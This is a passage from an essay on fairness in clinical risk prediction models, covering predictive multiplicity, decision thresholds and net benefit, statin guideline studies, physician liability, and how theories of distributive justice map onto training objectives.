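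Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two notions don't conflict in principle. Binns discusses an employer who adjusts a hiring model to select more women. A man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews and he didn't. He assumes that the recorded qualifications measure what should count. If women had to overcome more obstacles to get the same qualifications, a man and a woman who look alike on paper may not be alike in the relevant sense. The principle of treating like cases alike (consistency) and the egalitarian aim of removing the effects of bad luck can then support the same adjustment. Binns attributes apparent conflicts to unstated assumptions about what the decision is for and where the unfairness comes from. Binns adds that an individually fair model still generalises between people with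 the same features, which makes it a special case of group fairness.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects group measures because they treat similar people differently, since that person must then say in what respect the people are similar. The conflict remains, though, once a team has chosen its measures. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees equal rates of each decision in two groups only when the groups are distributed similarly under the chosen distance. If one group has more high-risk patients and distance means difference in risk, a team may have to give up either the condition or equal rates.

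*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) offers a compromise that changes decisions only for members of the disadvantaged group who seem to be getting a different decision because of their group. They get the decision they would have got as members of the other group. This protects the other group, but if group membership helps predict a patient's risk, removing its influence could make that patient's prediction worse.

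### Equally good models that disagree

A random mixture of models, such as the one MinimaxFair produces, can give a patient two different predictions if a doctor submits the same record twice. A single model gives the same prediction each time, but the choice of that model may have been just as arbitrary, because models with nearly the same overall performance can give conflicting predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

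*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves that models can have exactly equal error rates in every group and still disagree on individual predictions as much as their accuracy allows. For example, if 20 models are each wrong about 5% of the patients in every group, and no two are wrong about the same patient, then every patient gets a wrong prediction from one of the models. Group error can't distinguish between these models because it is the same for all of them.

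They also found that fairness methods can make the disagreement between models worse. In data on Brazilian college entrance exams, the methods reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the methods, predictions for half of the students varied much more with the random seed than before. In another test on school performance, about 20% of students received predictions comparable to a coin flip. One method did not have this effect, and its models agreed on 90% of the students.

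Long and colleagues use an example with one input to explain why a fairness constraint leads to more disagreement between models, even though it rules some models out. Without the constraint, a single threshold has the lowest error. The constraint excludes that threshold, and the best remaining options are two thresholds with the same error and the same fairness score. People whose input value falls between the two get a "yes" from one and a "no" from the other.

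In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) compared whose predictions different bias-mitigation methods changed on five datasets. The methods reached similar accuracy and fairness, but of all the people whose prediction changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed under every method. This is a strict measure, because a person is excluded if even one method leaves their prediction unchanged. The same method could also change different people's predictions from run to run. On income data, one method changed 11.6% of predictions in an average run, but only 4.2% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs. Another method, which uses no randomness, changed the same people's predictions every time.

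These experiments used no patient data and mostly concern yes-or-no predictions. They show that the problem is possible, but not how large it would be for a clinical risk model. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites several studies in which the amount of disagreement differed between demographic groups, so arbitrariness can itself cause group unfairness.

The simplest remedy is to average the predictions of many models. Suppose a patient's risk is 20% and two models predict 10% and 40%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, or 0.025 on average, while the averaged prediction of 25% has a squared error of only 0.0025. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share. In the experiments by Long and colleagues, averaging up to 30 models brought the variation back to about where it was before the fairness method was applied. The models also stayed fair, although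 the theory doesn't guarantee this. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) also notes that averaging over models trained on resampled patients makes individual predictions more stable.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that most measured unfairness between groups disappears once researchers account for arbitrariness, even without a fairness method. If this carries over to medicine, a team should stabilise its predictions before deciding whether it needs a fairness method. This can't remove every gap, though, because averaging predictions doesn't make one group's outcomes less noisy or its records more complete.

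Multiplicity also lets a team choose among models with nearly the best accuracy. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, show that a model picked at random from this set is usually much less fair than the fairest one, so a deliberate search is worthwhile. They also derive the probability that a person's prediction flips within this set, which depends partly on how certain the prediction is. Their set contains every sufficiently accurate assignment of "yes" and "no" to the people in the data, including some that no training method would find, so a real search will have fewer options.

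### Guarantees against harm

Some researchers try to rule out losses in advance. In 2019, Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed two conditions for models that use group membership:

- Rationality: no group would have a lower error under a model that ignores membership.
- Envy-freeness: no group would have a lower error with the predictions meant for another group.

The apnoea model fails the first condition for women over 60 and men under 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the two conditions "fair use". They also argue from consent that patients have a reason to withhold or misreport their age or HIV status if disclosing it makes their predictions less accurate. A team can check both conditions by training just one additional model, without the group inputs.

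Suriyakumar and colleagues ran this check on six clinical datasets. With logistic regression and a simple adjustment for each attribute, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in error rate on four datasets, and in AUC and calibration on five. They used a 10% significance level and tested four to six groups per dataset, so some of these violations may be due to chance. None of the ways they tested of including group membership avoided violations in every case. In one dataset on heart patients, giving each combination of age and sex its own adjustment removed a violation for older men but created one for older women.

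They also studied deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex to the model lowered test error by 1.4 points overall but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Men in the "other" category would have had an error 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. The remedy here was to give each group whichever model worked best for it: the one without race and sex, the one with them, or one trained on that group alone. For Black men, a separate model reduced error by 15.6 points compared with the model without race and sex. These numbers are rough because the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups. To confirm a gain half as large, a team needs roughly four times as many patients from that group.

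These checks require group labels, which hospitals may not have or may not be allowed to use. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) therefore uses an algorithm to form the groups. One model sorts patients into groups by their features, each group has its own prediction model, and the algorithm trains all the models together. It favors groupings in which each group does better with its own model than with the shared model or another group's. Cai and colleagues call meeting both conditions "fairness without harm". Unlike the skin-image benchmark's definition of that term, theirs doesn't require gaps between groups to shrink. It also protects only the groups that the algorithm finds, so the average error for Black women could still rise if they are spread over several of those groups.

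Neither version protects individuals, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not prefer the model assigned to them. Both papers describe the conditions as meaning that a majority of each group prefers its own model, but a lower error rate means only that more members go from a wrong prediction to a right one than the reverse. In the example at the start of this section, group B as a whole would prefer the new model, although its younger members would be better off with the old one.

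The conditions also assume that patients want accurate predictions. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish decisions in which nearly everyone prefers the same answer, such as who gets a scarce resource that would benefit every candidate. A patient competing for a place in a care programme may be better off with a risk score that is too high than with a correct one, and a guarantee of lower error would then not give that patient what they want.

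## When does a change in error change the care a patient gets?

A change in a patient's predicted risk affects their care only if it moves the risk across a decision threshold or influences whether the doctor uses the model. Suppose the threshold for recommending treatment is 5%. Correcting a prediction from 12% to a true risk of 30% lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0324 but does not change the recommendation. Correcting a prediction from 4% to a true risk of 6% lowers the score by only 0.0004 but leads to a recommendation for treatment.

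The recent change in US statin guidance shows how much treatment depends on the threshold. PREVENT gives lower risks than the older equations, but the guideline also lowered its thresholds. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the combined effect from survey data on 24,199 people. About 78% of adults aged 40 to 75 stayed in the corresponding risk category. With PREVENT and the old threshold of 7.5%, 10.4 million fewer adults would have been taking a statin or recommended one. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored 7.4 million of them. After both changes, recommendations fell by about 4 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among White adults, and rose slightly among women.

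These counts don't show who is better or worse off. If the older equations overstated someone's risk, losing the recommendation may be an improvement. To judge that, a team needs to know the patient's actual risk and how treatment affects people at that risk.

### Where a threshold comes from

Suppose treatment brings a gain *G* to a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and does harm *H* to a patient who would not. For a patient with risk *r*, the expected gain is *r* · *G* and the expected harm is (1 − *r*) · *H*. Treatment is worthwhile when the gain is at least as large as the harm, which means when *r* is at or above

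*t* = *H* / (*G* + *H*).

An example in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures quality of life on a scale up to 100. Patients with a disease score 94 if doctors treat it and 34 if they miss it, so treatment gains them 60 points. Healthy patients score 100 without treatment and 96 with it, so treatment loses them 4 points. The threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 60), or 6.25%.

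A threshold *t* also implies a value for *H*/*G*, which equals *t*/(1 − *t*). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

### Net benefit

The same ratio makes it possible to add up a model's good and bad decisions. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with each false positive weighted by *H*/*G*:

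net benefit = TPR · P(*Y* = 1) − FPR · P(*Y* = 0) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and P(*Y* = 1) is the incidence of the outcome. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

The ovarian tumour model from the first section put 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones above the 10% threshold. At that threshold, each false positive cancels one ninth of a true positive, so the model's net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894 ≈ 0.443. Extensive surgery for every woman would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to about 14 extra true positives per 1,000 women, with no additional needless operations.

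People weigh harms and benefits differently, so researchers often plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg suggest labelling the threshold axis "preference", because a low threshold suits someone who worries more about the disease than about the treatment.

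### The two-group example at different thresholds

In the earlier two-group example, group A has 90% of the patients and a true risk of 10%, and group B has a true risk of 30%. Standard training predicts 12% for everyone, and the worst-group objective predicts 30% for everyone. With a threshold of 20%, a false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive:

| Model | Who gets treatment | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B | Net benefit, all |
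|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-group objective | Everyone | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.100 |
| Standard training with group as an input | Only B | 0 | +0.125 | +0.0125 |

Under standard training, patients in group B don't get a treatment they should have. Under the worst-group objective they get it, but so does everyone in group A, where it does more harm than good. Of 1,000 patients, 900 are in A. Treating them produces 90 true positives and 810 false positives, a net loss equivalent to 112.5 true positives, while treating the 100 patients in B produces a net gain equivalent to 12.5. The model that has each patient's group as an input recommends treatment only for B, where the benefit outweighs the harm.

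At a threshold of 5%, every patient gets treatment under all three models. The worst-group objective still raises A's error by 0.0396 compared with standard training, but no patient's care changes. The same is true above 30%, where no patient gets treatment under any of the three. Standard training and the worst-group objective lead to different care only when the threshold is above 12% and no higher than 30%.

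An objective that balances error between groups may not lead to a compromise in their care. In this example, minimax regret predicts 20% for everyone, which gives both groups the same excess error. But at a treatment threshold of 20%, everyone gets treated, just as under the worst-group objective, and at 21% nobody does. The equal-error model, which predicts 50%, is even worse. At a threshold of 40%, everyone gets treated under this model although neither group should be, with a net benefit of −0.50 for A and −0.17 for B.

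### Which group is worse off?

A team could apply the worst-group objective to net benefit instead of error. If it had to choose between treating everyone and treating nobody in the example, it would treat nobody, because the worst group's net benefit would then be 0 instead of −0.125. The Brier score led to the opposite choice.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out a problem with such comparisons. Net benefit is zero for every group when nobody gets treatment, even though a group with more disease then suffers more. They therefore propose a measure that includes the burden of disease:

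subgroup net benefit = 1 − incidence + λ · net benefit.

Here λ is the share of the damage that treatment prevents in patients who would have the outcome, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a fully effective one. With λ = 0.5, treating nobody gives A a score of 0.90 and B a score of 0.70, while treating everyone gives them about 0.84 and 0.76. The lowest score rises, so the worst-group objective now favours treating everyone, although the average falls from 0.88 to 0.83. The worst-off group under net benefit is the one that the treatment policy harms, whereas under subgroup net benefit it is the one with more disease.

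Treating only B makes this choice unnecessary, since B gets its higher score and A stays at 0.90. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show more generally that if there is enough treatment for everyone who should have it, a team can maximise both the average and the lowest score by using the most beneficial model for each group. The team must know each patient's group to do this.

They tested the measure on type 2 diabetes, using data from 477,558 people in the UK Biobank, a research cohort. Patients with a five-year risk of 15% or more would join a programme to improve diet and exercise. They assumed the programme would reduce the incidence of diabetes by 58%. The model without ethnicity as an input underestimated risk for Asian, Black and other minority ethnic patients. Adding ethnicity raised Asian patients' benefit from the programme from about 23 to 55 units per 10,000 patients. One unit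 is the difference between an untreated person without diabetes and one with it. White patients gained about 7 units under the model with ethnicity. Referring a random 5% of patients also narrowed the gap between Asian and White patients, but by making both groups worse off.

Even when two groups have the same threshold, a true positive may be worth more in one of them. In the example from Wang and colleagues, a second group has a gain of 45 and a harm of 3, which again gives a threshold of 6.25%. Half of each group has the disease. The model finds 90% of cases in the first group and 98% in the second, with few false positives in either. Its net benefit over both groups is 0.469, compared with 0.467 for treating everyone. But treating everyone gives a slightly higher average quality of life, because most of the cases the model misses are in the first group, where each missed case means a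 loss of 60 points. A team that looked only at the overall net benefit would miss the best policy, which is to treat everyone in the first group and use the model in the second.

### The statin study

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether fairness methods lead to better decisions about statins. They used insurance records for 5.8 million US patients aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. The estimated ten-year incidence of heart attack or stroke ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients. The researchers evaluated decisions at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, which the guideline of the time used to define intermediate and high risk.

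The net benefit calculation depends on how much a statin reduces cardiovascular risk. In trials, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol lowered that risk by 22%. A moderate dose lowers LDL by about 43%, and the average patient had an LDL of 3.01 mmol/L, so the drug would lower it by about 1.29 mmol/L. The relative risk reduction is then 1 − 0.78^1.29, or 27.5%.

Taking a statin lowers a patient's risk from 7.5% by about 2.1 percentage points. Using 7.5% as the threshold therefore means treating the harm and inconvenience of ten years on a statin as equivalent to a 2.1% chance of a heart attack or stroke. Using 20% means treating them as equivalent to a 5.5% chance.

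The researchers compared standard training on all patients with a separate model for each group, penalties for differences between groups in log-loss or AUC, and group DRO based on either measure. They defined groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, by combinations of these, and by conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. The penalties and group DRO did not improve AUC for any group, and usually lowered it considerably. Several methods improved calibration for some groups. Separate models and the AUC version of group DRO slightly increased net benefit in some cases.

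Those gains disappeared when Pfohl and colleagues corrected every method's thresholds for miscalibration, and no alternative method had a higher net benefit than standard training for any group. The standard model somewhat overestimated risk. If patients with a score of 9% have an actual risk of 7.5%, for example, doctors who intend to treat at 7.5% risk should start treatment at a score of 9%. The alternatives had helped only by improving calibration near the threshold, which a team can do without changing how it trains the model.

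The result depends on the assumptions that the records captured outcomes equally well in all groups and that every patient above the threshold could get a statin. The researchers also assumed that the drug reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion and that its harm doesn't depend on risk. More than 80% of patients had an unknown ten-year outcome, for instance because they changed insurer or started a statin, so the researchers gave more weight to similar patients whose outcome they knew. The comparison may also favour standard training somewhat, since they tried several network designs for it but only one for the penalties and group DRO. Still, the finding fits the earlier comparisons on hospital records, where improvements were also mostly in calibration.

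### How equal error rates lead to treatment at the wrong risk

Equalised odds (equal true and false positive rates across groups) may sound like a requirement to treat groups alike, but it can force doctors to treat patients with the same risk differently. Suppose that a model correctly gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 25%, that the threshold is 10%, and that group B has more high-risk patients than group A:

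| Group | Patients at 5% | Patients at 25% | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 56% | 16% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 88% | 54% |

Penalising the unequal rates changes care in the following steps:

1. Without the penalty, doctors treat every patient at 25% and no patient at 5%, whatever their group. The rates differ only because a larger share of B is at high risk. More of B's cases occur among patients above the threshold, and so do more of its false alarms.
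2. The penalty raises the training loss because of this difference, even though the predictions are correct.
3. Training can lower the penalty by raising the scores of some low-risk patients in A, lowering the scores of some high-risk patients in B, or making the scores less informative for everyone. Each of these makes some predictions wrong.
4. Doctors go on treating from a score of 10%, which no longer corresponds to a risk of 10%. Under the best rule that equalises both rates, 31% of A's low-risk patients get treatment they should not have, and 21% of B's high-risk patients miss treatment they should have.

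Both groups now have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 43%. Net benefit has fallen from 0.033 to 0.019 for A and from 0.100 to 0.079 for B. This levels down patients' care, and B, the group with more disease, loses more.

Pfohl and colleagues saw a similar effect in the statin data. As they increased the penalty for unequal error rates, the rates converged and AUC fell in every group. A small penalty did little damage and even improved calibration, because the standard model had overestimated risk. With a large penalty, the scores bunched together around the overall incidence, too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients, and net benefit fell clearly in every group. Correcting the thresholds so that patients were treated at the intended risk recovered most of the loss, but it also made the error rates about as unequal as under standard training,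 or more so.

This is a particular problem when doctors follow a guideline, because a guideline's thresholds refer to actual risk. Thresholds for statins, for example, rest partly on event rates in trials. Suppose the threshold is 5%, but patients with a score of 5% really have a risk of 8%. Doctors who follow the guideline to the letter will then withhold statins from people whose risk is 6% or 7%, so the threshold is 8% in practice, even though nobody decided to change it.

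Developers can check for this by comparing predicted and observed risk near each threshold, separately for each group. An average over all scores may miss it, since overestimates at low risk can cancel underestimates at high risk. They also need to compare the size of the error with the evidence for treatment. If PREVENT predicted 1.5 times the actual risk for all Korean patients, as in the earlier example, the 5% threshold would correspond to an actual risk of 3.3%, which is still within the range where the statin trials found a net benefit. The 3% threshold for discussing a statin would correspond to an actual risk of 2%, which is below that range.

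Methods other than penalties have the same problem. Wilms and Heitz prove that separate thresholds for each group are optimal, and these thresholds are the same whether developers change the data, the training or the finished model's decisions. They also give an example in which a training method produced group-specific thresholds without access to group membership. A hospital may therefore be using different thresholds for different groups even if its model has no input for race or sex and its doctors apply one cut-off to everyone. If the team wants different thresholds, setting them explicitly is more transparent.

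### What calibration can miss

Calibration is arguably too weak a standard, since a well-calibrated model can still be bad at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients within a group. Suppose the model in the last example can do this in A but not in B, and gives everyone in B the group's average risk of 17%. It is still perfectly calibrated in both groups. But with a threshold of 10%, doctors treat everyone in B, including the 40% whose risk is only 5%, and B's net benefit is 0.078 instead of 0.100. With a threshold of 20%, they treat nobody in B, and its net benefit is 0 instead of 0.0375.

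Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report AUC and net benefit for each group as well as calibration. AUC reveals the problem only if it is measured within the group. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how well a model ranks patients within a subgroup from how well it ranks them relative to the wider population. In the example, the model correctly ranks B's members above A's low-risk patients on average, but it ranks patients within B no better than chance.

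The reply is a good argument against checking only calibration, but it doesn't support equalising error rates. If the records contain nothing that separates B's high-risk patients from the rest, no penalty can make the model separate them. Making A's predictions worse would bring the two groups' error rates closer together without helping anyone in B. If the information is there and the model fails to use it, a more flexible model or a separate one for B may help, and net benefit within B would show the improvement. Estimating net benefit within a subgroup requires enough patients. Wang and colleagues cite advice to start with the whole population for this reason, and suggest looking at subgroups when treatment may be worth more in some than in others.

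### When doctors choose whether to use the model

Net benefit calculations usually assume that doctors act on every prediction, but doctors can ignore a model, and fairness rules may affect how often they do. Since 2024, a US federal rule has prohibited healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. A later executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination, but the 2024 rule was still in force in October 2026.

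Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, use a mathematical model to study the incentives this creates. A firm designs an AI tool that helps a doctor choose between two treatments, one of which is right for the patient. The firm earns a fee for each use and decides how accurate to make the tool for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for example because there is less data on its patients. The doctor consults the tool only when unsure enough about which treatment is right, and then follows its advice. If the tool is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and its advice is wrong for one of those patients, the doctor may be liable.

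If the tool stays the same, liability makes doctors consult it less often for disadvantaged patients. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 to the patient, the tool is 75% accurate for disadvantaged patients, and the doctor counts using it as a loss of 0.1. Without liability, the doctor consults it when the estimated chance that the first treatment is right is between 35% and 65%. If being liable counts as a loss of 0.2, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%. Stronger liability can reverse this effect, because it gives the firm that makes the tool more reason to improve it for disadvantaged patients, and the firm eventually makes it equally accurate for both groups.

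Luan and colleagues also ask what happens if a regulator requires equal accuracy. Because accuracy for the disadvantaged group is expensive, the firm meets the requirement mostly by making the tool less accurate for the advantaged group. They prove that both groups can end up worse off. The following numbers, which satisfy their conditions with liability close to zero, show how. Each use costs the patient 0.2, and payment for using the tool offsets 0.15 of that in the doctor's eyes:

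| | Accuracy | Share of cases in which the doctor uses the tool | Average effect on a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, no requirement | 80% | 50% | −0.0125 |
| Advantaged, equal accuracy | 70% | 30% | −0.0225 |
| Disadvantaged, no requirement | 65% | 20% | −0.0200 |
| Disadvantaged, equal accuracy | 70% | 30% | −0.0225 |

The tool becomes more accurate for disadvantaged patients, but the doctor also uses it for more of them, including many for whom it isn't worth the cost. In this example, both groups would be better off on average if the doctor never used the tool, although patients with the most uncertain cases benefit from it. More generally, when liability is close to zero, the formulas imply that equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients only if the tool was already doing them more harm than good because doctors were using it for the payment. Luan and colleagues note that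 if using the tool leaves doctors worse off, for instance by damaging their reputation, requiring equal accuracy makes disadvantaged patients better off and advantaged patients worse off. Disadvantaged patients can also gain when the firm's fee is high enough for it to invest substantially in their accuracy.

The harm to disadvantaged patients is therefore mainly an argument against paying doctors for each use of a poor tool. The loss of accuracy for advantaged patients is more general, and follows from the difference in costs. Both results are theoretical. Luan and colleagues assume that doctors know the tool's accuracy for each group and that exactly equal accuracy removes this liability, though the federal rule provides no such exemption. They have no data on how doctors or firms have responded to the rule.

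## What moral arguments favour each objective?

Philosophers of distributive justice ask how a society should share benefits and burdens, and each of their main answers corresponds to an objective for training a model. The table applies five of these answers to the three invented models from the first section. Group A, with 80% of the patients, has errors of 0.060, 0.070 and 0.100 under models 1, 2 and 3. Group B has errors of 0.100, 0.090 and 0.100.

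| Position | What matters | Objective | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Total welfare | Lowest average error | Model 1 |
| Difference principle | Welfare of the worst-off group | Lowest worst-group error | Model 2 |
| Strict egalitarianism | Equality | Parity constraint | Model 3 |
| Prioritarianism | Welfare, with extra weight for the worse off | Lowest weighted sum of errors | Model 1 or 2, depending on the weight |
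| Sufficientarianism | Everyone having enough | Ceiling on every group's error | Only model 2 passes at 0.095, all three at 0.100 |

The matches assume that lower error means higher welfare, which is often untrue.

### Harsanyi against Rawls

The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi started from the same thought experiment, in which people have to agree on principles for their society's institutions without knowing their own position in society or even their talents. Rawls called this the original position.

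Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that rational people would maximise their expected welfare. Someone equally likely to be anyone would therefore choose the highest average welfare, which is the utilitarian choice. A patient who didn't know their group would have an 80% chance of being in A. Their expected error would be 0.068 with model 1 and 0.074 with model 2, so they would pick model 1.

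Rawls instead defended the difference principle, under which a society should make its least advantaged group as well off as possible. Harsanyi takes the principle to rest on the maximin rule, which judges every option by its worst possible outcome. A patient who followed the rule would assume they were in B and pick model 2.

Harsanyi thinks the rule leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York would have to choose a dull job there over an excellent one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash. In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the doctor would have to give the drug to the cancer patient under the difference principle, although it would help the other patient much more. The worst-off person's interests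 would take priority even if they were trivial and everyone else's losses were enormous.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) replies that a maximin criterion for fair distribution is very different from a maximin rule for choices under uncertainty, and that his reasons for the criterion don't depend on the rule. This answers the plane example but not the antibiotic example, which is about distribution. Rawls also thought that favouring one person because this produces more good overall treats the other person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that denying people a resource they had no prior right to isn't using them. If it were, giving absolute priority to the worst off would use everyone else in the same way.

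Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not just decision theory. Rawls's version of the thought experiment models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's models impersonality. If he is right, a team cannot decide which of them to follow by calculation.

Risk models can produce cases much like the antibiotic one, because a group with a high noise floor may gain little from extra weight in training. In the earlier example where a marker almost identified group B, the worst-group objective lowered B's error by 0.0007 and raised A's by 0.0397. It is hard to see why a team should accept that exchange, even if the difference principle is right for society.

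### Extra weight or a guaranteed minimum

Derek Parfit's priority view is less extreme. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, but a large benefit to someone better off can still outweigh it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a thesis that includes joint work with Hertweck, Loi and Heitz, expresses this for two groups as maximising

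*k* · (expected welfare of the worse-off group) + (expected welfare of the better-off group), with *k* > 1.

The larger *k* is, the closer this comes to maximin.

The formula weights the groups' errors without regard to group size. Model 2 lowers B's error by 0.010 compared with model 1 and raises A's by the same amount, so model 2 scores better for any *k* above 1. If the team instead counts every patient and multiplies only B's errors by *k*, model 2 scores better only when *k* is above 4, because A has four times as many patients. A team that wants to give priority to the worse off therefore still has to decide whether to count groups or people. It also has to choose *k*, because the priority view doesn't specify a value.

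Harry Frankfurt argued that people should have enough, and that equality beyond that has no moral importance of its own. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) illustrates this with ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but if eight people get five each, those eight survive.

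A ceiling on group error applies the same idea to group averages. Hertweck and colleagues instead count the individuals who reach the minimum, since half a pill is no better than none if it cures nobody. A group with an acceptable average error can still include many people whose predictions are useless. No model can meet a ceiling below a group's noise floor, while a high ceiling may not rule out any model. At 0.100, even model 3 passes, so the team needs a second criterion, such as average error.

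### The levelling-down objection

Strict egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because of its effects. Parfit's levelling-down objection to this view runs roughly as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes things better in at least one respect.
2. It is possible to remove inequality by making the better off worse off, without helping anyone.
3. Doing so would therefore make things better in one respect.
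4. But a change can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
5. So inequality isn't bad in itself.

It isn't enough to answer that levelling down is wrong overall, since the objection denies that it is better even in one respect.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to parity constraints, using cancer screening as one example. Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Its developers can satisfy a parity constraint by lowering the 90% to 70%. The model then misses cancers in the first group that it would have caught before, and nobody in the second group benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such results are common because researchers usually define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, and a gap shrinks whether one group improves or the other gets worse. The parity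 penalties tested on Stanford's patient records similarly made predictions worse within almost every group.

They propose minimum rate constraints instead, such as requiring a model to find at least 80% of cancers in every group. This is close to Frankfurt's position. The 80% minimum rules out the 70% solution, but a team that meets it by lowering the decision threshold will cause more needless biopsies.

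The objection also doesn't apply to every parity constraint. In one of the Stanford tests, penalizing violations of demographic parity made the model better at ranking Black patients by risk, so at least one group gained.

### What egalitarians can reply

One reply is that a change can be better in some respect even if it is better for nobody. Many people think it is bad when the wicked prosper, for instance, even if their prosperity harms no one. Egalitarians can likewise hold that inequality is bad even when it harms no one, and add that equality is only one value among several. According to Hertweck and colleagues, G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality in this way, as an account of what justice is before any compromise with other values. This reply may save egalitarianism as a theory, but it does little to justify levelling down in a hospital, where the competing value is patients'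 health.

Another reply is that equality can benefit people even when nobody's error falls. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the scope of egalitarian principles depends on the different ways inequality can be bad, some of which concern people's standing and how they relate to each other. If patients learn that a hospital knowingly uses a model that misses more cancers in their group, they may conclude that the hospital cares less about them and stop coming for screening. Equal performance could then improve their trust, their standing and perhaps their health. In that case the objection wouldn't apply, because the change would help someone.

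This is the best argument for accepting some loss of accuracy for parity, but it depends on facts that need to be checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers don't measure or report what they would need to justify levelling down. They also point out that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity. Patients who learn that a hospital deliberately made its model less accurate may also lose trust.

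Egalitarians could also argue that parity requirements bring about social change, because they give the better-off group a reason to demand better data for everyone. That might work in some cases, but in the theoretical model by Luan and colleagues, the firm met an equal-accuracy requirement mostly by making its tool worse for the advantaged group.

Hertweck and colleagues give parity a more modest role. They argue that theories of justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals, which no real system achieves, and that group measures should check whether departures from it fall unfairly on some groups. Suppose a biased teacher gives a B to every student who deserves one, except those in a small group, who all get a C. Grades hardly vary overall because the group is small, but comparing group averages reveals the bias. On this view, a gap between groups is a reason to investigate.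 This seems the most defensible use of parity in medicine, where gaps in error can come from bad data or from different rates of disease.

### Does the difference principle apply to prediction?

The worst-group objective takes its form from Rawls, but he was concerned with how well off people are, not how accurately a model predicts their outcomes. Hertweck and colleagues object that research on minimax fairness gives no moral reason to care about accuracy scores. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that the approach assumes all harm comes from low accuracy or high log-loss. Lower error may not benefit a patient if it leaves their treatment unchanged.

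The group with the highest error is also not always the worst off. In the income predictions that Singh and colleagues discussed, men had the highest error, so the worst-group objective improved predictions for the group that earns more on average. In the Stanford data, the objective mostly favoured the group with the highest death rate. A disadvantaged group can also have low error, for example when a model predicts healthcare costs instead of needs.

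Rawls also meant the difference principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. This weakens both Harsanyi's antibiotic example and the analogy with risk models. Training for the worst-off group also skips a step that Rawls required. He gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so, as Hertweck and colleagues explain, someone who followed him would rule out every option that denies people fair opportunities before choosing the remaining one that is best for the worst off.

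Defenders can reasonably reply to the point about institutions that PREVENT helps determine who is offered statins across the United States, so it is more like a tax rule than a decision about one patient. This reply is less convincing for a model that one hospital uses to plan its beds.

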